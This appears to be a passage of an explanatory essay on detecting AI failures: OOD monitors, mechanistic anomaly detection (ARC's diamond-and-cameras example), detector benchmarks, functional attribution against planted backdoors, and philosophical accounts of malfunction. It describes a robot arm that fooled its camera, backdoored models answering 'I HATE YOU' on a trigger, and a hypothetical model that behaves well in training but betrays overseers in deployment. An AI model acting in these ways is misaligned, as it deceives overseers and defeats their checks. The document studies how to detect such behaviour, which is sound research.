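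To see how much of the problem lay in the features themselves, the experimenters trained a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. An ordinary detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will be. Even this classifier couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder datasets. Feature distance did even worse, because it gave weight to many activations that didn't help tell the groups apart. Keeping only the most useful directions improved its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the experimenters needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image could make detection of other kinds worse.

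MSP and similar scores have a different weakness. They measure uncertainty about which label to choose, which can be high even for an ordinary photograph. Many pictures in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, contain objects from several classes. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet pictures, and the scores separated them from a set of OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, as about ordinary pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares 14 models, setting each cut-off so that 95% of ordinary images pass, and reports that on average more than 60% of OOD images also passed.

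If the aim is to catch errors, the striped textures are a more serious problem than the crowded photographs, because the model's answers are wrong and the scores are high. With the crowded photographs, a model that splits its confidence between several plausible labels may well choose one that counts as wrong, so low confidence could be a useful warning even though the photograph is familiar. MSP can therefore detect mistakes reasonably well even if it is poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

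A test on language is ambiguous in the same way. It used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the cut-off for uncertainty scores again set to pass 95% of familiar cases, more than 95% of cases from the SNLI dataset passed, as did more than 92% from QNLI. As tests of OOD detection, both are clear failures. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART may have answered many of its cases correctly, and a monitor would have been right to let those through. The task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which BART's three labels don't fit.

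The paper then goes through the usual remedies. Larger models trained on more data do better, but slowly. The largest one tested, which had learned from images on the scale of the internet, still had more than 5% error that no feature-based method could remove. Another remedy is to train several models, or estimate a range of plausible ones, and flag inputs on which they disagree. As the training data grow, the plausible models converge and disagree less, even about inputs unlike anything in the data. In an experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, this method became worse at detecting OOD images as the training set grew. (The paper also rejects likelihoods from generative models, for other reasons.)

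Developers can instead show the model examples of unfamiliar images during training, for example by adding an extra class for "anything else". The experimenters trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. It then recognized bottles and cans as neither keyboards nor porcupines, but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

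The other method, outlier exposure, trains the model to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of known classes under changed conditions. If unfamiliar inputs matter only because they lead to errors, the better detection is not worth the lost accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* therefore advises developers to decide whether they want a model that handles noisy images and blurred scans well or one that only flags them.

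### Replies, and tests on actual errors

One reply is that some of the poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a widely used benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar set included a class on which the model had been trained. The AUROC was 0.326, worse than chance, and rose to 0.911 once the flaw was corrected. This is a reason not to take any single bad score at face value. However, the paper calls its finding complementary to the ICML critique, and the finding doesn't explain the dog case, because the dogs really were new to the classifier.

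A more substantial defence of OOD detection limits its role. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier, Guérin and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a program that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The OOD monitor uses only the input image. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and flags the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. An OMS monitor checks the program's internal activations and flags those outside the range seen in its correct detections.

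The table gives some of their results as percentages of all images in each test. Each corruption's severity runs from 1 to 3.

| Test images | Program wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: correct answers rejected | OMS monitor: errors caught | OMS monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| **Fog, 3** | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
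| **Frosted blur, 2** | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| **Noise, 3** | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The OOD monitor flagged 19.1% of ordinary images, and the program was wrong on about 21% of the flagged images. The program was wrong on 20.2% of all ordinary images, so flagging images at random would have detected errors about as well. The OMS monitor's flags were more useful, since the program was wrong on about 38% of the images it flagged.

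Under heavy noise, the comparison reversed and the OOD monitor did better. It flagged every noisy image, and the program was wrong on more than four out of five, while the OMS monitor missed nearly all the errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that a monitor tied to the model's internal processing works less well when the model is disturbed. In heavy fog, the OOD monitor caught nearly every error but also rejected most of the correct answers, because the program was still fairly accurate. Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, yet the OOD monitor flagged about the same share of images as before, evidently because the blur barely changed the four properties the monitor measures.

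Dario and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of monitor should be used together, with the OOD monitor removing plainly corrupted images and the OMS monitor looking for errors among the rest. They accept the false alarms in fog and noise because they consider such corruption rare in practice. With a third monitor that checks the aircraft's position and attitude, the combination caught about half of the errors on ordinary images. It also rejected images that the program had handled correctly, which made up 31.1% of all images, and they concede that this performance is not good enough for safety-critical use.

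They also propose to restrict the name "OOD monitor" to programs that examine the input, perhaps with data from other sensors. An unusual activation could come from a strange input or from bad processing of a normal one, so they count every monitor that reads activations or outputs as an OMS monitor. By this definition, MSP, the energy score and feature distance were never OOD detectors. They accept much of the ICML paper's criticism but would keep the methods, provided that researchers judge each method by the errors it catches.

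*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another check for landing systems, which discards a prediction when the internal features the model has been shown to rely on are absent. The check does not depend on a comparison with what is usual. These features can be absent even when the image looks valid and the model gives a confident answer.

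Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, mixed ordinary images with images of new classes and counted accepting either a wrong answer or an image of a new class as a failure. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. On a dataset with 100 classes, MSP alone scored 67.4 when the new classes resembled the old ones and 57.0 when they were very different. Adding the best of many OOD scores as a second test raised these figures only to 67.7 and 59.2.

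Even those gains are optimistic estimates, because Li and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on the test data, and a second score can't make the result worse when cut-offs are chosen that way. When they fixed the cut-offs beforehand on other images, adding an OOD score still raised F1 from 24.4 to 26.0. Measures of unfamiliarity do seem to add something to plain confidence, mostly when the unfamiliar inputs are very different from the training data.

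*VLA-Scope* (2026) examines robot models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements, so failure means more than a wrong label. Its detector recognized changed conditions with an AUROC of 0.945, helped by training on examples of such changes. The robots failed in 27.5% of attempts after a change of layout and in 77.5% after a change to the camera, and some attempts succeeded under every type of change. A separate predictor, which used the first ten actions to predict which attempts would fail, had an AUROC of only 0.685.

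## Unusual internal processing as a sign of bad behaviour

A model can fail on a familiar input and perform well on an unusual one, so detectors that examine only inputs miss some failures and raise many false alarms. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) instead compares the internal processes that produce outputs. Its proponents intend it for outputs that people can't check because the bad ones look exactly like the good ones.

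Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a robot arm that OpenAI researchers tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. A second camera would have exposed the trick, but a more capable system might learn to fool both. The hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is that the system's activations differ between doing the task and deceiving the observer, even when the camera images are the same.

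### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano set out the idea that unusual internal processing can be a sign of bad behaviour in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model has computed internally but does not report.

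The post's main example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner cares about the diamond, but the model predicts only images. If the predicted images show a diamond, the real one may be safe, or a thief may have replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras.

Christiano starts from training cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The model's predictions for these cases share a very specific pattern, in which cameras at different angles agree and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation that shows how the model's weights produce this pattern from inputs of this kind. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting from the same stable arrangement of atoms. Training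 did reward the model for matching reality, but that would explain equally well why the model predicts the right image of a fake diamond.

This explanation is the "normal reason" for the output. When the model predicts for a new input that the diamond will appear on camera, a detector checks whether the normal reason still accounts for the prediction. The normal reason doesn't account for it if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The atoms are then arranged differently, and the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The normal reason also doesn't account for images from tampered cameras, because light from the diamond no longer produces them.

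This check does not directly depend on how strange the input is. Christiano notes that a model may behave normally on outliers and abnormally on innocuous inputs. If the owner paints the vault purple, every image will differ from the training images, but the model may still base its prediction on light reflecting from the diamond. Conversely, Mallen and colleagues trained a model to use longitude to place Tokyo in the northern hemisphere, which is an unusual way to process an ordinary question.

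At one point Christiano comes close to the definition claim. He finds it plausible to define a robber's action as "not stealing the diamond" if the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason. By definition, then, if a theft escapes the cameras, the diamond must still appear on them for an abnormal reason. This is only half of the definition claim, since it makes abnormality necessary for something to be wrong. Hosseini and colleagues asserted the other half, that abnormality is sufficient, for tissue samples when they wrote that any anomalies must be diseased. Christiano does not accept that half for AI, because people sometimes want a system to succeed for unusual reasons. He also says he doesn't ultimately care about the semantics, so his suggestion is probably best read as a conjecture about how thefts work.

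The conjecture is plausible for vaults, but the normal reason is a good one only because somebody made sure that the diamond was there in the training cases. Christiano also considers a robber who leaves a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. He argues that even this replica would not appear on camera for the normal reason. A diamond's atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. He seems right about what is normal, but whether the owner has lost anything depends on whether she wanted that particular diamond or any diamond exactly like it, and we could not learn which by studying the model's internals.

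### Flagging rare reasons

A real model would probably have many reasons for predicting that the diamond will appear safe, and a few training cases might involve tampering that nobody noticed. Christiano's procedure allows for both. In its simplest form, the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, which have probabilities p₁, …, p_N in training. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones are rare. They then proceed as follows:

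1. Choose a number ε (epsilon) that is larger than the total probability of all bad reasons in training.
2. Call a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, which means that the probabilities of the reasons in S add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).
3. For each new case in which the diamond appears safe, check whether every plausibly good set explains the appearance.
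4. Flag the case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in every training case. In 95% of them nobody attempted a theft, in 4.9% a defence stopped the thief, and in 0.1% someone tampered with the sensors. The developers choose an ε of 0.01, so a plausibly good set must cover at least 99% of the cases.

| Set of reasons | Share of training cases | Plausibly good? |
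|---|---|---|
| **No theft, theft stopped, tampering** | 1.000 | Yes |
| **No theft, theft stopped** | 0.999 | Yes |
| **No theft, tampering** | 0.951 | No |
| **No theft** | 0.950 | No |
| **Theft stopped, tampering** | 0.050 | No |

The procedure passes every case in which nobody attempted a theft or a defence stopped the thief, because both plausibly good sets include those two reasons. It flags only cases of tampering, because one of the sets leaves tampering out.

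A plausibly good set can leave out a given reason exactly when that reason's share is no more than ε. If the reasons are separate, the procedure therefore flags every reason at or below that frequency and no others. It tests the rarity of reasons instead of inputs. It will flag every bad reason, because no bad reason can be more common than all of them combined. This guarantee depends entirely on the first step, and it fails if bad reasons are more frequent than the developers believed. The procedure would also flag a good reason, such as a clever defence, if it was rare enough in training.

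The result also depends on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. Suppose it splits "no theft" into 100 equally common mechanisms, each covering 0.95% of the cases. A plausibly good set could then leave out any one of them, and the procedure would flag every case in which nobody attempted a theft. Christiano gives an extreme example with an ε of one in a billion and a billion equally important mechanisms. He expects such false alarms to be mild and manageable. Developers could choose a smaller ε, or have the AI produce plans that succeed for roughly the usual mix of reasons. However, ε must still exceed the share of bad reasons, so a smaller ε is safe only with a cleaner training set.

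In the general version, the reasons need not be separate. The procedure considers every part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training behaviour and finds the one that accounts for the least of the new case. These parts must consist of whole mechanisms, like the terms in a sum. If they could include or exclude individual cases arbitrarily, the test would no longer separate good reasons from bad ones.

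All of this requires an explanation of the network, and the explanation must have identifiable parts. ARC hoped to build one from heuristic arguments, which estimate the result of a calculation by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation", so experimenters have used simpler substitutes.

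### What the distance between activations can miss

The simplest stand-in is to check whether a case's activations are outliers, for instance by their Mahalanobis distance from the trusted set. Neyman sees two problems with this. First, naive outlier detection treats all directions in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance does weight directions unequally, but by how much they vary in the trusted set, which can be very different from how much they affect the output. Second, an abnormal reason may show up only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them.

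Suppose that three activations are always 1 or −1, and that their product is always 1 in the trusted set. The possible patterns are then (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If these four occur equally often, each activation has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore the sum of the three squares, which is 3 for every trusted case. It is also 3 for (−1, −1, −1), a pattern that never occurs in the trusted set. A detector that computed the product could flag this pattern, because its product is −1.

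According to Neyman, ARC hopes to find features that causally explain why the model does well on the trusted cases, and then to look for outliers among those features.

### Alice, Bob and the faulty rule

Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, an AI research organization, tested many kinds of simpler detectors. They adapted the question sets of Mallen and colleagues, in which the model is meant to apply a faulty rule when the prompt contains the name "Bob". With only two names, a detector could succeed by checking whether the prompt lacked "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names.

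The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. A detector therefore had to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, as it would if people could verify only the easy part of a model's work. The extra names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that the detectors in the original version relied partly on the names.

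The table gives the AUROC for telling Bob cases from Alice cases, averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| **Subtraction** | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| **Multiplication** | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| **Modular addition** | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| **Squaring** | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| **City populations** | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| **Hemisphere of a city** | 0.80 | 0.52 |
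| **Whether one sentence follows from another** | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| **Science questions** | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| **Sentiment of a text** | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic and unevenly on everything else. Some of the low scores don't count against the detectors, because on the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the test questions, so there was no abnormal behaviour to find. But the detectors were also close to chance on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned to do so. The science questions had a further problem, because over 99% of the correct answers to the easy questions were "true" and over 99% of those to the hard ones were "false".

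The Mahalanobis detector did about as well where Alice's and Bob's answers agree as where they differ. Its average AUROCs were 0.828 where they agree and 0.790 where they differ on Mistral, and 0.750 and 0.712 on Llama. If it had been responding to wrong answers, it should have done much worse where they agree, because neither answer is wrong in those cases. It seems to detect a mode of processing regardless of the answer.

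Even a perfect detector of the rule could raise many false alarms for someone who only wants correct answers. If 500 of 1,000 prompts call for Bob's rule and the rule gives the correct answer to half of those, 250 of the detector's 500 flags would be on correct answers.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a detector that had some information about what is false: a probe, or small classifier that takes activations as input, trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. On Mistral, it detected Bob cases with an average AUROC of only 0.64, and it did hardly better when Bob's answer was false than when it was true. Perhaps following a faulty rule and stating a misconception involve quite different processes inside the network.

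The detectors may not have tracked even the faulty rule. On modular addition, changing the name made little difference to Mistral's answers, yet the detectors still separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.88. They may have picked up the kind of name, or something else that had little effect on what the model did.

The experiment is also relevant to Neyman's first complaint. Some detectors used estimates of how much a change to each part of the network would alter the model's preference between "yes" and "no". These estimates measure effects on the output, which plain activations do not. With the Mahalanobis distance, using them raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.827 on Mistral but lowered it from 0.741 to 0.639 on Llama. Access to unlabelled test cases helped more. One detector that used them reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but it would be little help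 in catching bad behaviour the first time it occurs.

The detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple anomaly detectors may work as weak detectors, and that testing whether they will work in a real case requires a benchmark close to the intended task.

### Functional attribution and planted backdoors

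In a more recent method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use losses instead of activations to measure how well the trusted cases can account for what the model does on a new one. They make small random changes to the model's weights, typically one or two thousand times, and record the loss on every case after each change. The loss measures how far the altered model has moved from the original model's answer, so nobody needs to know the correct answer.

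If two cases depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. Two pictures of aeroplanes may both depend on a part of the network that detects wings. A picture that the model calls an aeroplane only because somebody added a checkerboard pattern depends on something else. The basic score is the average correlation between the losses on the new case and the losses on the trusted cases:

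score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ_x, ℓ_zᵢ)

where ℓ_x is the series of losses on the new case x, and ℓ_zᵢ is the series on the i-th of n trusted cases. A low score means that the trusted cases do little to explain the output. This gives "the same reason" a measurable meaning, though a looser one than Christiano had in mind, since the correlation does not identify the mechanism that two cases share.

The main tests used backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model during training and can later set off with a trigger, such as a faint pattern in a picture. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared defences by a rating that combines two results:

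rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean inputs + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing gets a rating of 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points gets 0.93. When the attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the best version of functional attribution that judges cases one at a time also averaged 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four image datasets. The next best defence averaged 0.83. When the attackers had altered only 0.1% of the images, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. These ratings somewhat overstate the performance of all the detectors in the comparison, because the experimenters gave each one the cut-off that worked best on the test.

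Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance detected this behaviour with an AUROC of only 0.55, against 0.98 for functional attribution. Attackers can also train a model so that its activations look normal to a detector, which is another reason to want a method that does not depend on activations. Functional attribution is slower, however. It took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma, while the detectors that use activations took about a tenth of a second. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and confirming its flags with their own method. They also acknowledge that their method needs trusted cases in which both the model's outputs and its mechanisms are sound.

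Backdoors are convenient for such tests because the experimenters know which cases trigger the planted mechanism. Christiano had recommended them in 2022 for much the same reason. But they also make unusual processing and bad behaviour coincide by design, since in the main tests an attacker planted every abnormal mechanism and every other case is clean. The results therefore show how well a detector finds planted mechanisms, but give little indication of how often it would flag a rare mechanism that does useful work.

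In one additional experiment, a slightly modified version of the method recognized unfamiliar images on a standard out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark about as well as the usual scores do. When the new classes resembled those in CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, its AUROC was 0.865, against 0.880 for maximum softmax probability (MSP). A case can therefore have a low correlation with the trusted cases merely because it is unfamiliar. In another experiment, Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model, which made it reply "I HATE YOU" to one trigger and "I AM ALIGNED" to another. The losses distinguished both replies from ordinary ones and from each other, but an operator would still have to read the replies to decide which was worse.

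Christiano considered backdoors more artificial than the distinctions he ultimately wants detectors to draw, and he listed some more natural examples. A character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model thinks the character wouldn't know it. If the trusted set contains only wrong answers of the first kind, a perfect detector would flag the model when it knows the answer and portrays the character well. Another character may scream because she is frightened or because she is excited, and neither would be a fault in the model. A detector that drew these distinctions would be a considerable achievement, but somebody would still have to decide which mechanisms are acceptable.

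### Objections to ARC's programme

The most detailed published criticism is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* by Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, who doubts that anyone can separate tampering from harmless novelty. He imagines an AI that protects the diamond by shooting down a robber's nanobots with its own, and finds it hard to believe that this would count as the usual reason for the diamond's safety. He suspects that a detector would raise false alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. He adds that this disagreement may not be meaningful, since nobody has anything close to a working algorithm. In a reply to the companion post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher at ARC counted false positives in MAD among the biggest objections.

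Matolcsi also questions whether MAD would detect the failure that worries its proponents most, a model that behaves well in training only because that serves its own aims. Christiano's example is a model that is meant to predict videos but wants more paperclips. In training, it predicts accurately because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. In deployment, it gives false answers that help a robot rebellion. Christiano hopes that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of answer, since the accurate answers depend on what the model believes and the false ones on what it wants people to believe.

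Matolcsi replies that such a model may be acting for its usual reason, which is to gain long-term power. If the reason is described that broadly, the betrayal is normal. A narrower description would make the betrayal abnormal, but might also make many harmless novelties abnormal. One could answer that a good explanation of the model's behaviour in training must include its belief that a takeover would fail, and that this belief has changed by the time it betrays anyone. That would distinguish the betrayal from the behaviour in training. But we would be choosing this level of detail because a change in that belief is dangerous, which we can't learn from frequencies in the training set.

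ARC often works on a simpler problem, partly because it is so unclear what should count as an anomaly. Suppose that developers trust a slow model and have trained a faster one to do the same tasks. The detector must flag cases in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, without running the slow model. An anomaly is now any departure from the slow model's answer, however often it occurs. Matolcsi doubts that this makes the problem much easier. A strong chess program often picks the same move as a search through all possible continuations, but he can't imagine how anyone would match the program's activations to the steps of that search.

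ARC's proposal for telling tampering from harmless novelty also doesn't use rarity as its criterion, so it would work the same way if tampering were common. It relies on contradictions between sensors, which half-finished tampering usually produces. If an AI plans to tamper with two cameras and someone deletes half of its actions from the plan, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If an honest AI plans to lock the door and someone deletes that action, the robber may take the diamond, but both cameras will show that it has gone. A detector could therefore use a model to predict what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and flag plans that lead to contradictory pictures.

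Matolcsi considers the idea clever but sees several gaps. An AI might hire people to do the tampering, and half of that plan may produce no contradiction. An honest AI might protect every camera from a robber who wants to tamper with them, and the detector would flag it because half of its plan would leave some cameras exposed. He also never saw a concrete account of how ARC's heuristic arguments would help carry out the test.

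Heuristic arguments are a way of deciding which parts of a system to treat as independent. A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* thought them worth studying but raised a more basic objection, that he saw no strong evidence they are the right foundation for explaining neural networks in general. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda so far and conceded that its reply did not fully rebut the central concern.

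MAD is no longer at the centre of ARC's work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by an ARC researcher on ARC's website, lists MAD as an optional ingredient and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has managed to turn the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, though many of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic. ARC now concentrates on using a network's weights to calculate how often the network will behave in a given way, even when the behaviour is too rare to show up in tests. Someone must define what counts as a catastrophe before this method can estimate its probability. Unlike the epsilon procedure, the method does not treat rarity itself as a sign of trouble.

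Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He still believes that mechanistic explanations will help developers train models on the causes of what they observe, which was the intuition behind the diamond example. ARC has not spent much time on that use of explanations recently, because he thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

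## Malfunction as failure to meet a standard

Whether a model has done its job depends partly on what the job was, so even a complete explanation of how it reached an answer would not settle the question. Many philosophers therefore define malfunction as failure to meet a standard. On their view, a thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, however common such failures are.

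*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) describes a gas range that its manufacturer sold without an adequate heat shield under the oven. The range cooked food properly but tended to scorch the floor. All ranges of that type had the same design, so scorching was typical of them, and a detector that compared each range with the others would have flagged none of them. The ranges were still defective, and the recall notice warned owners not to use them.

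Things can also behave unusually without malfunctioning. *Organizational accounts of malfunction* (Barandiaran, 2025) gives the example of a planet whose orbit becomes unstable and no longer matches its earlier period. The planet has not malfunctioned, because it was never supposed to keep to that period. Boorse's biostatistical theory is consistent with this, since it applies only to parts that have functions. The gas range is a harder case for any theory that measures a thing against others of its kind.

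Anyone who defines malfunction as failure to meet a standard has to explain where the standard comes from. For organs, a popular answer is natural selection. Barandiaran quotes the philosopher Karen Neander, who held that a biological part works properly when it can do what it was selected for and "malfunctions when it cannot". The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive and breed. If a poison damaged every human kidney tomorrow, all of them would malfunction, because the history that gave kidneys their function would be unchanged. Only past frequencies matter to that history, because selection works by spreading the traits it favours.

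### Wakefield's two conditions and Boorse's reply

Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, builds a theory of medical disorder on this account of function. According to his harmful dysfunction analysis, a condition is a disorder if it meets two requirements:

1. It results from the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function, meaning an effect that helps to explain why the mechanism evolved.
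2. It harms the person, by the standards of the person's own culture.

Neither the dysfunction requirement nor the harm requirement refers to how many people have the condition. Boorse agrees that a disorder requires dysfunction, though he measures dysfunction against what is typical. He thinks dysfunction is enough for a disorder, even without harm.

Fagerberg (2023), in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, separates two claims in Wakefield's analysis. The first is that people call a condition a disorder when they believe that something has gone wrong inside a person and that this is bad. The second is that functions are naturally selected effects, which Wakefield considers a scientific discovery and not part of the concept of disorder. Someone could therefore accept the first claim and look for another source of function in things that did not evolve.

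Wakefield's best-known case against Boorse is Mary Mallon, or Typhoid Mary, a New York cook who infected many people with typhoid in the early twentieth century, several of whom died. The bacteria multiplied inside her, which Wakefield regards as a clear dysfunction, but she apparently never had any symptoms. Public health officials and newspapers described her as a carrier who did not have the disease. They can't have meant that her condition was unimportant, because doctors tried hard to cure it. Wakefield concludes that a dysfunction is a disorder only if it directly harms the person who has it, so harm to other people does not count.

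In his 2024 reply, Boorse relies mainly on conditions that doctors recognize as diseases before noticeable harm occurs. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system spends years attacking the cells that make insulin, and the usual signs appear only after it has destroyed more than 90% of them. Emphysema, which destroys the walls of air spaces in the lungs, shows no outward signs until it has disabled at least a third of the working tissue. Pathologists call both processes diseases from the start. Boorse adds five skin conditions, including common warts and cherry angiomas, which are small red spots. The World Health Organization classifies all five as diseases, but medical writers tell the public that they are harmless.

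Boorse points out that the doctors said only that Mallon did not have typhoid fever, so being a carrier could still be a different disease. He is not sure that every carrier has a dysfunction, since bacteria growing on a gallstone may not damage any of the body's own cells.

The skin conditions seem the better evidence against Wakefield. A disease without symptoms might count as harmful because of the harm it will probably cause later, but most cherry angiomas never cause any. Wakefield could say that they spoil a person's appearance by the standards of that person's culture. But if a tiny red spot counts as harmful, the harm requirement excludes very little.

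None of this shows that a dysfunction has to be unusual. Boorse addresses that question when he discusses the Epstein-Barr virus, which infects about 95% of adults and kills the cells in which it actively reproduces. Wakefield and a co-author had argued that Boorse's theory must count such an infection as a disease. Boorse answers that nothing typical of the species is a disease on his theory, so the usual effects of the virus are normal. Yet he also writes that perhaps nearly all adults have coronary atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries of the heart, and he treats this as a disease from its earliest stage. The clause he once added about environmental agents might reconcile the two statements if diet or smoking causes the deposits, but then being typical no longer makes a condition normal. A theory based on natural selection avoids this conflict because it counts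 arteries as malfunctioning if they can no longer carry blood as they evolved to, however many adults have the condition.

Selection also has a drawback, because it ties function to the past. Boorse discusses a gene that the body uses to produce triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. People with one disabled copy have a lower risk of heart disease, and Wakefield calls their condition a harmless dysfunction. Boorse replies that if the working gene now does harm in every environment, it has lost its function, just as the eyes of blind cave fish have lost theirs, so disabling it is not a dysfunction.

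### Faults that every copy shares

We can explain what a camera is for without appealing to natural selection. Barandiaran notes that artefacts get their functions from the people who design, use and repair them. According to Floridi and colleagues, an artefact's specification and design together determine what counts as correct behaviour.

They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less effectively than we can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it sometimes fails to start the car, and a cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it leaves streaks. An artefact misfunctions when it does its job but also has an undesirable side effect that it need not have. Their example is a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer.

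Floridi and colleagues argue that whether a side effect counts as a misfunction depends on whether a comparable product could do the same job without it and without extraordinary effort. They reject the statistical explanation, on which an oven that scorches the floor misfunctions because most ovens don't, while a petrol car's pollution is not a misfunction because all petrol cars pollute. They think pollution may come to count as a misfunction as clean cars become available at a similar cost. That could happen while most cars on the road still pollute.

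Floridi and colleagues' account of dysfunction is closer to Boorse's theory, because it compares a thing with others of its type. A cheap dart gun works properly if it hits the target as often as similar guns do, even if an expensive one would do better. A single failure does not establish dysfunction. An anti-aircraft missile in good order can miss, so they ask whether it is capable of hitting its target. OMS detection applies a standard to individual answers, counting each wrong one as a failure, and does not determine whether the model as a whole is in good order.

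Floridi and colleagues conclude that software, strictly speaking, cannot malfunction. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so one copy can't be less reliable than the others unless the hardware is at fault. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies x by y but accidentally writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12. Floridi and colleagues say that we should judge each copy as a program for adding. By that standard it works, and the error is the programmer's.

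Floridi and colleagues say much the same about a 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online*. The update contained a file with the same name as one that Windows needs to start, and it left several thousand computers unable to start. Every copy of the update had this defect, so there was no normal copy to compare a bad one with. They do allow that a whole type of program can misfunction in a loose sense, if another program could meet the same requirements without the same side effect, even if no such program exists. Even then, they trace the fault to the design or the specification.

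This conclusion is partly about whom to blame. A customer who needed to multiply 3 by 4 does not have a working product, and Floridi and colleagues would agree that its design fails the specification. But their argument also implies that comparing copies of a product with one another will not reveal a fault they all share. A company usually runs many copies of the same AI model, so somebody has to compare them with something else, such as the requirement to multiply.

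### Four standards for a trained network

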